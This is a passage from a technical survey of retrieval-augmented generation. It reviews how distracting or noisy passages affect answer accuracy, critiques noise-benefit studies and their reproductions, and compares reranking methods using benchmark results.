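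Later benchmarks control the wrong answer more tightly. *MemToC* (2026), which tests conflicts between a model's memory and its tools, distinguishes near from far substitutes. A near substitute for a year is 1 to 15 years off, and a far one is 80 to 400. It also leaves out people with Wikipedia articles in more than 40 languages, since a model might reject a famous name only because it is famous. *PrismRAG* (2025) has a critic score each generated passage from 1 to 5 for relevance, distraction and format, and uses the feedback to write a better one. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) puts newer dates on old documents to imitate websites that republish old news.

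In the *Sieve and Sage* test (Won, An and Lee, 2026), a "negated" passage denies the correct answer, for example by stating that the Burj Khalifa is not the tallest building in the world. A model that overlooks the "not" will reply "Burj Khalifa", and a string match will mark that reply correct. Amiraz and colleagues would have excluded this passage because it contains the answer.

### "On the Road Again"

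One question in the study by Amiraz and colleagues is which movie has the song "On the Road Again" (the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*). The modal-statement passage for this question says that many people incorrectly believe that Willie Nelson's song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Its distracting effect was 0.97 for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.00 for the 3B versions of Falcon and Qwen. It was between 0.31 and 0.44 for the 7B and 8B models, and 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B.

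When Falcon-3-3B received the gold passage, which names the correct movie, followed by this one, it answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. It copied that answer from this passage even though the passage describes the claim as a misconception. When given a related-topic passage about other Nelson songs in other films instead, the model answered correctly.

Larger models handled this disclaimer well, but not every near-miss passage has one. Another question was when the anime series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network (April 2005). A search with a reranker returned a real passage about a later English dub, which reached the channel on September 29, 2007. Its distracting effect was 1.00 for all seven models, including the 70B one. The passage is accurate, but a reader must know about the earlier dub to see that it doesn't answer the question.

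### One distractor beside the gold passage

Amiraz and colleagues tested whether these scores predict wrong answers when the model also has good evidence. Using Natural Questions, they paired the gold passage with one distractor and averaged the results over both orders of the two passages. They called a distractor hard if its score was above 0.8 and weak if it was below 0.2. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer.

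| Model, by size | Correct with gold only | Points lost to a weak distractor | Points lost to a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5% | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |

A hard distractor lowered scores by 5.9 to 11.5 points, and a weak one by 0.5 to 5.4. Even Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81.1% to 75.2% with a hard distractor. The weak distractor also serves as a control for the presence of a second passage. Scores were lower with a hard distractor than with a weak one, by 4.9 points for the 70B model and by 6.1 to 8.2 points for the others. Much of the small models' extra loss therefore comes from having any second passage, and the harm specific to a hard distractor varies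 less between models than the total loss does.

These losses are large compared with the 0.9% that Wang and colleagues found for true near misses beside a gold passage, but the two studies tested different cases. Amiraz and colleagues picked passages that already had a high distracting effect, some of which contained deliberately written wrong answers. Wang and colleagues used only questions that each model could answer both unaided and with the gold passage, and their near misses were single claims that named the year, place or person. The losses in the table are therefore closer to the harm a bad passage can cause than to the effect of an average one.

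The seven models mostly had trouble with the same passages, and the rank correlations between their scores were very high. Amiraz and colleagues concluded that the distracting effect is largely a property of the passage. If so, a builder can score passages with a small open model and use the results to test a larger one. But the ranking of passages transfers between models better than the scores themselves. One passage about the origin of "Roses are red" scored 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.05 for Llama 3.3 70B. In Wang and colleagues' tests, OLMo 2 13B followed a near-miss passage presented alone 72.8% of the time, compared with 16% to 26% for five other models of broadly similar size.

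### Higher-ranked wrong passages distract more

Amiraz and colleagues also found that, among passages without the answer, those near the top of the search results had the highest average distracting effect, and the average declined further down the list. Adding a reranker raised the average for the top five positions. A wrong passage ranks high because it has features that the retriever matches to an answer, and the same features probably mislead the language model too.

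Reranking may still improve prompts overall, because the averages cover only wrong passages and a good reranker leaves fewer of those near the top. But the wrong passages that remain are more harmful, so a builder who only counts them before and after an upgrade will overestimate the improvement.

A search method that finds more good passages can also return more near misses. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) tests whether answers keep to the perspective that a question asks for. Embedding search returned passages from the right perspective 47.4% of the time, compared with 43.5% for BM25, but it also returned passages from competing perspectives more often, 36.5% of the time compared with 32.2%.

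### Code repositories

Near misses in code often use the same names and structure as the correct code but do something different. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) tests code search with programming problems that are worded similarly but need different algorithms, and with failed solutions to the right problem. *What to Retrieve for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation?* (2025) found that even in ordinary use, supplying code that merely looks similar sometimes lowered performance.

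Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact-driven Context Filtering For Cross-file Code Completion*, measured the harm of each retrieved piece of code without relying on abstention. Their task was to fill in missing lines $Y$ of a file, using the rest of the file $C$ and a chunk $c$ from elsewhere in the project. They compared the log-likelihood $L$ that the model assigned to the true lines with and without the chunk:

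$$S(c) = \frac{L(Y \mid C, c) - L(Y \mid C)}{|L(Y \mid C)|}$$

The published formula omits the absolute value, but log-likelihoods are negative, so without it a helpful chunk would get a negative score. A chunk counts as helpful above 0.10 and harmful below −0.05. For example, a chunk that lowers the log-likelihood from −20 to −22 scores −0.10 and counts as harmful.

Of the top ten chunks retrieved for each completion, 15% helped and 5.6% did harm. At least one harmful chunk appeared in 19.8% of the completions. Removing the harmful chunks raised StarCoderBase-3B's exact-match rate from 47.3% to 50.0%, while removing the neutral ones left it almost unchanged at 47.0%. Unlike the distracting effect, this score distinguishes a passage that helps from one that merely prompts an answer. But computing it requires the true lines of code, so a builder can use it to label test data but not to filter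 live requests.

For questions about code, the evidence is less clear. *Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan et al., 2026) matched developers' questions to Java projects by searching for the project's name, so some questions had nothing to do with the project. When the system retrieved project code for these questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score fell from 7.5 to 6.2 out of 10 and GPT-4o's from 7.1 to 4.2. Alebachew and colleagues link this drop to the distracting effect. Claude's results support this explanation, since its score on related questions rose. GPT-4o also lost 1.7 points on related questions, so some of its decline on unrelated ones probably came from the multi-agent setup.

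Unrelated text seems to do little harm to newer coding agents. *VibeMemBench* (2026) inserted six sentences on topics such as dumplings and the weather into the prompts of three agents working on real repositories. The share of tasks they solved fell by 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

### Results on newer models

Whether the losses have shrunk depends on the kind of distractor. They appear smaller for documents that share the question's subject but were not written to mislead. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, tested three newer models on 270 questions about long documents. They added four other documents of 10 to 40 pages each, either on the same subject or chosen at random:

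| Model | Source document alone | With four random documents | With four on the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 74.8% | 70.7% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 70.7% | 68.2% |

Adding four related documents lowered the scores of gpt-5-mini and grok-4.3 by about 6 points, roughly as much as a single hard passage lowered Llama 3.3 70B's. Gemini-3.5-flash lost only 0.7 points, or two questions. This suggests progress but can't establish it, because Luo and colleagues chose documents for their subject, not for containing a tempting wrong answer, and ran each condition only once.

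Distractors written for a particular question can still cause large losses, but the size of the loss is hard to predict. Lee and colleagues found that such passages lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions that draw on several news articles, while random documents lowered it only to 81.0. On SealQA, a set of difficult search questions, the written distractors lowered the same model's score by less than 2 points. The open model gpt-oss-120b showed the opposite pattern, losing 4.6 points on MultiHop-RAG and 22.8 on SealQA. A model that resists distractors on one kind of question may therefore not resist them on another. Models of the same generation can also differ. In *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, GPT-5's precision stayed fairly stable when documents from the wrong perspective were added, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much more vulnerable.

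These tests do not cover the strongest models of late 2026. Wang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to check their questions, but the largest model they tested for distraction had 32 billion parameters.

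## Unrelated documents and formatting noise

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Power of Noise* that adding random passages to the prompt raised accuracy by up to 35%. This was surprising because a random passage, unlike a near miss, seldom contains a wrong answer to copy, so it should do little harm and no good. The paper advised builders to retrieve three to five passages and fill the rest of the prompt with random ones, but later work gives little reason to do so.

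### The original experiment

Cuconasu and colleagues tested four small open models on Natural Questions, compressing them to 4-bit precision to save memory. They prompted each model to extract an answer of at most five tokens, or to reply NO-RES if no document contained one. They cut off replies after 15 tokens and counted a reply as correct if it contained a reference answer.

In one test, the prompt held the gold passage and a growing number of random Wikipedia passages. When the gold passage came last, next to the question, MPT 7B's accuracy rose from 21.5% to about 29%. Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell from 56.4% to 48.6% with one random passage, then rose to 58.6% with fourteen. Falcon 7B's only fell. When the gold passage came first, eighteen random passages lowered Llama 2's accuracy to 34.7%.

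The 35% figure comes from a more realistic test, in which Llama 2 received 15 random passages followed by the top four search results. The random passages raised accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%, a gain of under 7 percentage points, or 35% in relative terms. Accuracy was 27.9% with random Reddit posts instead and 26.3% with strings of random words, so the gain did not depend on what the added text was about.

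The proposed explanation concerns how the model spreads its attention weights over the prompt. If token $i$ gets weight $a_i$ and the weights sum to 1, their entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i a_i \log a_i$$

Attention entropy is low when a few tokens receive nearly all the attention weight, and earlier research had linked extremely low values to degenerate output. Cuconasu and colleagues found that random passages tripled the entropy and suggested that this might keep the model out of that low-entropy state, but they left the question open. The tripling is weak evidence because the maximum entropy for $n$ tokens is $\log n$, so a longer prompt allows higher entropy whether or not the answers improve.

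### The reproduction

In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with the original settings and got nearly the same results. They then changed the settings to see whether the effect persisted.

They concluded that 4-bit compression was not the cause. That holds for MPT, which still gained about 10 points at full precision. But their figures show no gain for full-precision Llama 2. It scored 60.9% with only the gold passage. It scored 53.6% with fourteen random passages in one set of runs and 61.0% in another.

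Among newer models, Mistral 7B, Falcon 3 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B all did best with only the gold passage. Llama 3 8B seemed to benefit from noise, rising from 14.6% with the gold passage alone to 67.9% with fourteen random ones added. A score of 14.6% is implausibly low for a model that has the answer in its prompt, so Mazuryk and colleagues read the outputs. They found that 73.6% were placeholder text, such as a blank followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)", and 98.5% of these were wrong. Placeholders therefore account for about 85% of the errors. For example, when asked how many death row inmates there are in the US, Llama 3 wrote a blank and a request to extract the answer, although the gold passage gave the number as 2,718.

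A likely cause is the missing chat template. Developers train chat models on text with special markers that separate the user's message from the reply. The original experiment left these out, and without them a model may continue the prompt as if it were a worksheet. Mazuryk and colleagues added the template, then raised the reply limit to 100 tokens, then replaced the instruction. Each row of this table keeps the changes above it:

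| Settings | Llama 2, gold only | Llama 2, 14 random added | Llama 3, gold only | Llama 3, 14 random added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt and limit | 60.9% | 61.0% | 14.6% | 67.9% |
| Chat template | 9.1% | 22.9% | 67.5% | 35.2% |
| 100-token limit | 54.7% | 68.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| New instruction | 81.3% | 78.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |

The same random passages appear to raise Llama 3's score by 53 points in the first row and lower it by 32 in the second. With the template, the models began to answer in sentences, which the 15-token limit cut off. One reply to a question about an election ended at "The answer can be found in Document [20971079](Title: Georgia". Cut-off replies made up 46.0% of Llama 3's errors with the gold passage alone and 73.6% with fourteen random passages, and this increase made the noise look very damaging.

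The longer limit removed most of this problem, but Llama 2 still appeared to gain 14 points from noise. With only the gold passage, 51.7% of its wrong replies contained NO-RES, sometimes next to an attempted answer. For example, a model replied "Emily Morgan" and then NO-RES when asked who the Yellow Rose of Texas was named after. The reply was marked wrong because the reference answer was "Emily D. West", although the gold passage gives Emily Morgan as another name for her.

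The new instruction dropped the five-token limit and the NO-RES option. All five models then scored 0.2 to 2.6 points lower with fourteen random passages than with none.

The only remaining gain was for Qwen 2.5, which rose from 76.1% to 78.4% with fourteen random passages under a different instruction that asked for a short answer and allowed the model to say it was unsure. The other four models fell. Qwen may have declined less often when it had more text to read, but the accuracy figures don't show whether it did. The instruction without an unsure option gave Qwen 87.1% with no random passages, so changing the wording raised accuracy about five times as much as adding the passages.

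In their reproduction, Mazuryk and colleagues tested the revised settings only with the gold passage next to the question. They reproduced the 35% result, which used real search results, but only under the original settings. The low scores there suggest a similar problem, since the top four results contained an answer for 47.8% of questions but Llama 2 answered only 18.7% correctly. The instruction that worked best also doesn't let the model abstain, an option many systems need.

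Random documents do not appear to help newer models either. Lee and colleagues added one to the prompts of seven reasoning models on three RAG benchmarks. All 21 scores fell, by 0.5 to 29 points (median 7), though the longer input may explain some of the loss.

### Kinds of noise that seem to help

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, also reported that some noise is beneficial. Their benchmark, NoiserBench, gives the model a gold passage with one kind of noise and asks it to choose among the correct answer, two false ones and "Uncertain". They ran eight open models on 300 questions from RGB, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues. Averaging seven of the models separately from Llama 2 13B changes the picture:

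| Added to the gold passage | All eight models | Llama 2 13B | Other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.2% | 29.3% | 78.3% |
| Strings of random words | 79.6% | 72.3% | 80.7% |
| Text mixed with links or code | 78.1% | 40.0% | 83.5% |
| Off-topic passages | 62.3% | 18.0% | 68.6% |
| Passages on the topic, without the answer | 66.2% | 26.0% | 72.0% |
| Text with spelling errors | 66.5% | 14.3% | 74.0% |
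| Passages with a false answer | 25.4% | 14.0% | 27.0% |

Random words raised the average by 7.4 points, and Llama 2 13B alone accounts for 5.4 of them. With only the gold passage, it scored 29.3% on questions where guessing gives 25%. Vicuna 13B, a version of Llama 2 further trained on conversations, scored 80.3% with the same passage. Llama 2 13B therefore probably had trouble giving its answer in the required form, as Llama 3 did in the reproduction. Counting the replies that named no valid option would show whether it did. Wu and colleagues suggest that noise leads to more standard answer formats. In samples of 100 questions per dataset, though, they found better formatting with noise in 26 cases on average and without it in 23.

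The remaining gain of about 2 points from random words may be real, since all seven other models improved, but they answered the same 300 questions, so their results aren't independent. Links and code brought a larger gain of about 5 points. But ChatGPT wrote those passages from the question, the answer and supporting evidence, with instructions to preserve the answer, so the models may have improved because they read the answer twice.

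Wu and colleagues also classify off-topic passages as beneficial because they slightly raised two models' average scores across seven datasets. On RGB, however, such passages lowered the eight models' scores by an average of 10 points, and Vicuna's fell from 80.3% to 52.0%. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to weaker models and cite Llama 3 70B as one that benefits, but its gain of 0.33 points amounts to one question in 300.

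One of their examples of noise correcting an answer is doubtful too. The question is whether 200 men lying end to end could cover the base of the Great Pyramid. Llama 3 8B answered "True" without the noise and "False" with it. The benchmark counts "False" as correct, but the gold passage puts the base at 756 feet and a man's average height at 5 feet 9 inches, so 132 men would span one side.

### Changes of form that keep the content

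Web pages can contain the same facts in different wording, markup or sentence order. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how much such differences affect answers in *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*. They retrieved 100 Wikipedia passages for each of 1,000 Natural Questions items and changed the form of each passage. To check that the meaning stayed the same, they had a model judge whether the original and changed passages implied each other, and they confirmed that the changes had not removed the answer.

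These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B, using passages with the answer and questions that the model could answer unaided. The middle columns give shares of all cases:

| Change to the passage | Right answer became wrong | Wrong answer became right | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler wording | 7.8% | 9.2% | +1.4 points |
| Formal, academic wording | 6.0% | 8.4% | +2.4 points |
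| Sentences in reverse order | 5.1% | 4.1% | −0.9 points |
| JSON | 7.0% | 4.7% | −2.3 points |
| HTML | 11.9% | 3.7% | −8.2 points |
| Markdown | 2.3% | 5.5% | +3.1 points |

Simpler wording changed whether the answer was right in 17% of cases but barely changed average accuracy. Markup had a larger net effect. The model answered 67.0% correctly with Markdown and 55.8% with HTML. That 11.2-point gap is larger than the 6.7-point drop that a hard distractor caused for the same model in tests by Amiraz and colleagues. For Mistral 7B, the gap between Markdown and HTML was about 5 points.

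These figures may overstate how much form affects reading. Yang and colleagues' instruction, adapted from *The Power of Noise*, kept the five-token limit and the option to refuse, so HTML may have led to more malformed replies or refusals. Many of the changes in results after adding metadata (a date or web address) may also have been random. For a harder test set, Yang and colleagues picked cases in which both small models had switched between right and wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B should have switched again in all of them, but its results stayed the same in 94% of the metadata cases.

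Larger models were less sensitive to form on this harder set, but it still affected them. With a Twitter address added as the source, GPT-4o's result stayed the same in 89% of cases. Making the model reason first did not reliably help. DeepSeek-R1's result stayed the same in 83% to 88% of cases, depending on the kind of change, compared with 94% to 97% for DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from. Chain-of-Note, which has the model write a rationale before answering, made Qwen2.5 72B's results less stable for four of the five kinds of change.

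Training worked better. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the correct answer over a wrong one for both versions of a passage. On web pages found with Bing, which were unlike the training passages, the share of steady results rose from 87.5–97.0% to 94.5–98.0%.

Scanned documents are harder because damage to their layout can destroy information. *Optical character recognition* (OCR) software turns page images into text, and *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (2026) compares its accuracy with that of the final answers. On watermarked pages, OCR accuracy was 80.5% and answer accuracy was 90.2%, so the answering model made up for many of the errors. For tables split across pages, OCR accuracy was 40.7% and answer accuracy was 63.8%. The model made up for even more errors there, but over a third of its answers were still wrong. In *StruNRAG*, Gao, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that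 structural damage also consistently made retrieval worse. Builders should therefore check the extracted text before assuming the answering model is at fault.

### Checks before reporting an effect

An unusually low score with only the gold passage is the easiest warning sign to spot. If a model gets 15% or 30% of questions right when the answer is in its prompt, the tester should find out why before adding noise. Running a closely related model on the same prompt can help, as the comparison of Llama 2 13B with Vicuna shows.

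The tester should then read raw replies from every condition and count the cut-off replies, refusals and placeholders in each, because an artifact creates a false effect when it is more common in one condition than another. Most software for running models records whether a reply ended naturally or hit the token limit, which makes cut-off replies easy to count.

The comparison should use the model's own chat template, allow enough output for a full-sentence answer, and include a second wording of the instruction. An effect that appears under only one wording, like Qwen 2.5's gain, is a finding about that prompt. If the deployed system sometimes has to abstain, both wordings should allow abstention.

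When testing a change of format, the tester also needs to run the unchanged prompt twice, because some answers will differ between identical runs. Only changes in excess of that baseline can be attributed to the format. Any average across models should be reported with the results for each model, since a single model can account for most of a gain.

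## Reranking the retrieved passages

A reranker reads the question and passages together and reorders the retriever's top results, usually 100 or fewer. The system then passes the first few to the answering model. The number of passages reranked is set separately from the retrieval depth *k*.

### Scoring passages one at a time

The most common type of reranker is the cross-encoder. It takes the question and one passage as a single text, so every word of the question can affect how the model interprets every word of the passage. For the bridge question, it can compare "second" in the question with "first" in the 1887 passage.

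A language model can do this job by replying TRUE or FALSE to whether the passage is relevant. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning in Document Ranking*, define the score of passage $i$ as the probability of TRUE:

$$s_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i(\text{TRUE})}}{e^{\ell_i(\text{TRUE})} + e^{\ell_i(\text{FALSE})}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's raw score for each word. If the gold passage gets raw scores of 3 for TRUE and 0 for FALSE, its relevance score is 0.95. If the 1887 passage gets 1 and 2, its score is 0.27.

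A cross-encoder scores each candidate separately, so it can process them in parallel. But 100 candidates require 100 passes, and none can start before the question arrives. In *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured 210 milliseconds per question for a cross-encoder with 100 candidates, compared with 25 milliseconds for embedding search.

### Ranking a list

A language model can also compare passages directly. The prompt numbers them, and the model replies with an order such as [3] > [1] > [2]. Long lists may not fit into one prompt, so rankers usually work through them in overlapping windows, starting from the bottom. With 100 candidates, the model first ranks numbers 81 to 100. It then ranks the best ten of those together with numbers 71 to 80, and so on. This takes nine calls, in which the model reads 180 passages, counting repeats. A gold passage at the very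 bottom must rank in the top half of every window to reach the final ten.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonRank*, noticed that this creates a problem for training. The usual measure of ranking quality is NDCG@10, which gives more credit to relevant passages near the top. With $r_i = 1$ for a relevant passage at position $i$ and 0 otherwise, it is

$$\text{NDCG@10} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

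where $Z$ is the sum for the best possible order. In a window with two relevant passages, placing them 1st and 11th scores 0.61, while placing them 9th and 10th scores only 0.36. Yet the lower-scoring order is safer, because both passages move on to the next window. ReasonRank's training therefore also rewards recall within each window, along with similarity to a reference ranking. Rewarding NDCG@10 alone lowered its average score on BRIGHT, a benchmark of searches that require reasoning, from 35.7 to 34.2 out of 100.

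### How much answers improve

A better ranking doesn't guarantee better answers. Three studies measured the answers themselves:

- Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, reranked the first 25 results for 1,500 factual questions from three benchmarks and gave the top five to Qwen 2.5 7B.
- Liu, Yan and colleagues reranked 100 results from the embedding retriever Contriever for Qwen3 8B. Their standard cross-encoder had learned from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches.
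- Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (2026), in *Rerank Before You Reason*, used BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 questions that call for repeated searches. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b searched and answered at medium reasoning effort, and the same model reranked the first 50 results of each search.

| First stage | Questions | Correct without reranking | Correct with reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Three factual benchmarks | 51.2% | 59.3% |
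| BGE embeddings | Three factual benchmarks | 68.0% | 68.5% |
| Contriever embeddings | Natural Questions | 45.8% | 46.1% |
| Contriever embeddings | WebQA | 39.5% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3 embeddings | BrowseComp-Plus | 40.4% | 58.0% |

The gain from reranking depends on the first-stage retriever. A reranker can't recover a gold passage that the retriever missed, and moving one up adds little if it is already among the first five. In one test on scientific claims, *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) reported a recall of 0.87 for the first 50 results, which is the ceiling for reranking them. BM25 probably left more gold passages between positions 6 and 25 than the BGE embeddings did, so the reranker had more room to improve its results. Even so, BM25 with a reranker scored almost 9 points below BGE without one, which suggests replacing a weak retriever before adding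 a reranker.

The half-point gain with BGE amounts to eight questions in 1,500. It may understate the benefit, since reranking added 2.3 to 3.3 points when Cuconasu and colleagues ordered the passages differently in the prompt. Reranking can also substantially improve the results of a modern embedding retriever. On BrowseComp-Plus, reranking 50 candidates raised the share of needed documents found in the first five results of a single search from 14.9% to 30.9%.

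Other rerankers reached about 54% on Natural Questions with the same 100 candidates, so the ceiling doesn't explain the Contriever results. The standard cross-encoder was a poor choice, and the wrong reranker can also hurt results on specialist text. In *SciRet* (2026), a cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO lowered precision at 5 on scientific papers from 0.600 to 0.404. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) compared several rerankers on 1,656 statements about an amoeba. A small general reranker worsened BM25's ranking and moved the right article for one statement from 2nd place to 60th. A biomedical reranker and a much larger general one both improved the ranking.

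### Convincing wrong passages

The main objection to rerankers is that they promote whatever looks most like an answer, including passages that are close but wrong. Amiraz and colleagues found that higher-ranked wrong passages distract more. In tests by Cuconasu and colleagues, over 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the first ten results from the embedding pipelines. *Language Model Re-rankers are Fooled by Lexical Similarities* (2025) argues that shared wording misleads rerankers, although it acknowledges that its datasets weren't built to measure whether rerankers prefer similar passages to gold ones.

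On ordinary questions, the benefit of reranking still seems to outweigh this harm, since it raised accuracy for both retrievers and in every passage order that Cuconasu and colleagues tried. The objection is stronger when the question contains a false assumption. For example, the passages that best match "How does shark cartilage stop tumors?" may be those that repeat the false claim that it does.

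Liu, Yan and colleagues responded by training a cross-encoder on usefulness instead of relevance. They had a language model rewrite each training question in five misleading ways, some with false assumptions and some with an unrelated remark added. One rewrite asks who painted the Mona Lisa while calling it Michelangelo's portrait. A teacher model then answered each version from one document at a time. The document's score is the share of versions that the teacher answered correctly:

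$$s_d = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\big[M(\tilde{x}^{(k)}, d) = y\big]$$

where $M$ is the teacher, $\tilde{x}^{(k)}$ a misleading version of the question, $d$ the document, $y$ the correct answer and $K = 5$. A document that led to four right answers scores 0.8. The cross-encoder learned to predict these scores and to rank one useful document above ten that the misleading question had retrieved and that never led to a right answer. The score doesn't subtract what the teacher could answer from memory, so on an easy question a useless document can score well.

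The resulting system, CoRM-RAG, did best on misleading versions of 3,610 Natural Questions items:

| Ranking method | Original questions | Misleading versions | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever alone | 45.8% | 39.5% | 25 ms |
| Cross-encoder trained on web searches | 46.1% | 40.9% | 210 ms |
| Cross-encoder trained on the misleading questions | 54.3% | 48.0% | 210 ms |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 51.0% | about 20 s |
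| CoRM-RAG | 53.9% | 52.6% | 215 ms |

CoRM-RAG beat the standard cross-encoder by 11.7 points on misleading questions, but 7.1 of those points came from the training data, because an ordinary cross-encoder trained on the same data gained that much. The method added the other 4.6 points, and it added nothing on the original questions. Its advantage may also be narrow, because the test used the same three kinds of misleading wording as the training. Leaving one kind out of training lowered scores by 5 points on false assumptions about names and 8 points on other false beliefs. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, CoRM-RAG led the cross-encoder trained on the same data by only 1.2 points.

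Training a reranker on usefulness can also narrow the range of passages that reach the prompt. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) evaluated Rank4Gen, a ranker trained on the answering model's preferences, and found it the best at avoiding duplicates but the worst at choosing complementary documents, which matter for questions that need several facts.

### Training on distractors and reasoning before ranking

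ReasonRank takes another approach to near misses, search results that share words with a question but don't help answer it. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, picked out such results and wrote out its reasoning for ranking them alongside useful passages. A model trained on about 13,000 of these rankings learned to reason before ordering passages. On BRIGHT, the 7B version raised the retriever's NDCG@10 from 30.6 to 35.7, and the 32B version raised it to 38.0. Training the 7B version only on the web-search part of the data gave 30.1, no better than the retriever's original order. These scores measure ranking, and the table of answer results gives reason to doubt that answers would improve as much.

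The varied training data may matter more than the reasoning. Lu and colleagues trained rerankers with and without reasoning on the same data and found that those without it ranked passages better. For 8B cross-encoders on BRIGHT, the direct version scored 26.8 and the reasoning version 20.7. Reasoning made the model more likely to call a passage relevant, which hurts ranking when most candidates are irrelevant. For list rankers the gap was much smaller, with 27.1 for the direct version and 25.9 for the reasoning version. ReasonRank's own comparison favored reasoning, 35.7 to 33.6. The two studies used different base models and retrievers, so it is still unclear whether reasoning improves list ranking. Reasoning is faster in list rankers because the model reasons once per window, and ReasonRank ran 2 to 2.7 times as fast as a reranker that reasoned about each passage separately.

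Neither approach solves the problem of passages that imply an answer without stating it. Rerankers performed poorly on such passages in *Inferential Question Answering* (2026), and further training on the task helped little.

### Evidence late in a passage

Rerankers also correct a weakness of embedding search that has nothing to do with near misses. An embedding has to represent a whole passage in one list of numbers, and the opening tends to dominate. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) grouped SQuAD questions by where the answer appears in its passage. These are some of the NDCG@10 scores, out of 100:

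| Model | Answer in the first 100 characters | Answer after character 500 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 76.6 | 79.5 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 85.2 | 71.1 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| BGE reranker v2-m3 | 93.5 | 94.5 |

Late evidence doesn't affect BM25, because it counts words wherever they occur, or the reranker, because it can match the question against each part of the passage. The passages averaged 117 words, so cutting documents into short pieces doesn't remove the problem. The answering model often could have used the late evidence. In tests by Fayyaz and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 93.6% of questions correctly from documents with the key sentence placed among unrelated ones. Embedding retrievers had ranked the same kind of document below text without the answer.

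Much of this position bias comes from training data. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, trained eight models on questions about the beginning, middle or end of documents, and each favored the part it had trained on. Training on an even mixture of these questions reduced the models' sensitivity to position by 56% to 87%. Yu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which rerankers picked up the bias from skewed data, so a reranker's training data should vary where the answers appear. A reranker also can't recover a passage that the embedding search left out of the candidates, but adding BM25 results to the candidate list can bring in passages that the search missed.

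### Scoring too many candidates

Retrieving more candidates raises the maximum possible recall, but it also gives the reranker more chances to make a mistake. Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024), in *Drowning in Documents*, tested this on eight collections, in some cases with 5,000 or more candidates per question. Rerankers usually helped when given fewer than 100 candidates. Beyond that, recall at 10 generally fell, often below that of the embedding retriever alone. Reranked BM25 results from company documents, however, kept improving with more candidates, though embedding search was nearly twice as effective as BM25 on those documents before reranking.

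Some of the errors were strange. For a question about how a chemical binds to a protein, the reranker moved the right paper from the retriever's first place to 35th, and moved a study of exercise for older people from 3,646th to third. Even rare errors of this kind matter when there are many candidates. If a reranker wrongly scores 0.2% of irrelevant passages higher than the gold passage, then on average 0.2 of them will rank above it with 100 candidates and 10 with 5,000, which is enough to push the gold passage out of the first ten.

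A list ranker using GPT-4o-mini held up better than the cross-encoders. The 2025 revision by Jacob and colleagues also calls the decline gradual, whereas the original called it precipitous. Later evidence suggests that list rankers have limits too. In *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026), answers stopped improving or got worse beyond 30 candidates on one benchmark and 40 on another, possibly because the ranker had to read them all in one long prompt. Sharifymoghaddam and Lin, who ranked in windows of 20, still saw gains at 50 candidates.

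### When a reranker is worth its cost

A builder can estimate a reranker's possible benefit before installing it by comparing recall at *k* with recall at the planned number of candidates. If the first 5 results contain the answer for 80% of questions and the first 50 contain it for 83%, even a perfect reranker could supply a missing answer for only 3% of questions. It might still help by replacing near misses, but a gain of half a point, as with the BGE embeddings, would be hard to justify in a system that has to respond quickly.

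If the gap is wide, a natural first step is to test a small cross-encoder on the system's own questions, reranking 20, 50 and 100 candidates. On BrowseComp-Plus, a cross-encoder with 0.6 billion parameters raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, at high reasoning effort, from 41.4% to 52.9%. Accuracy reached 56.0% when gpt-oss-20b reranked the candidates itself, but this took more compute.

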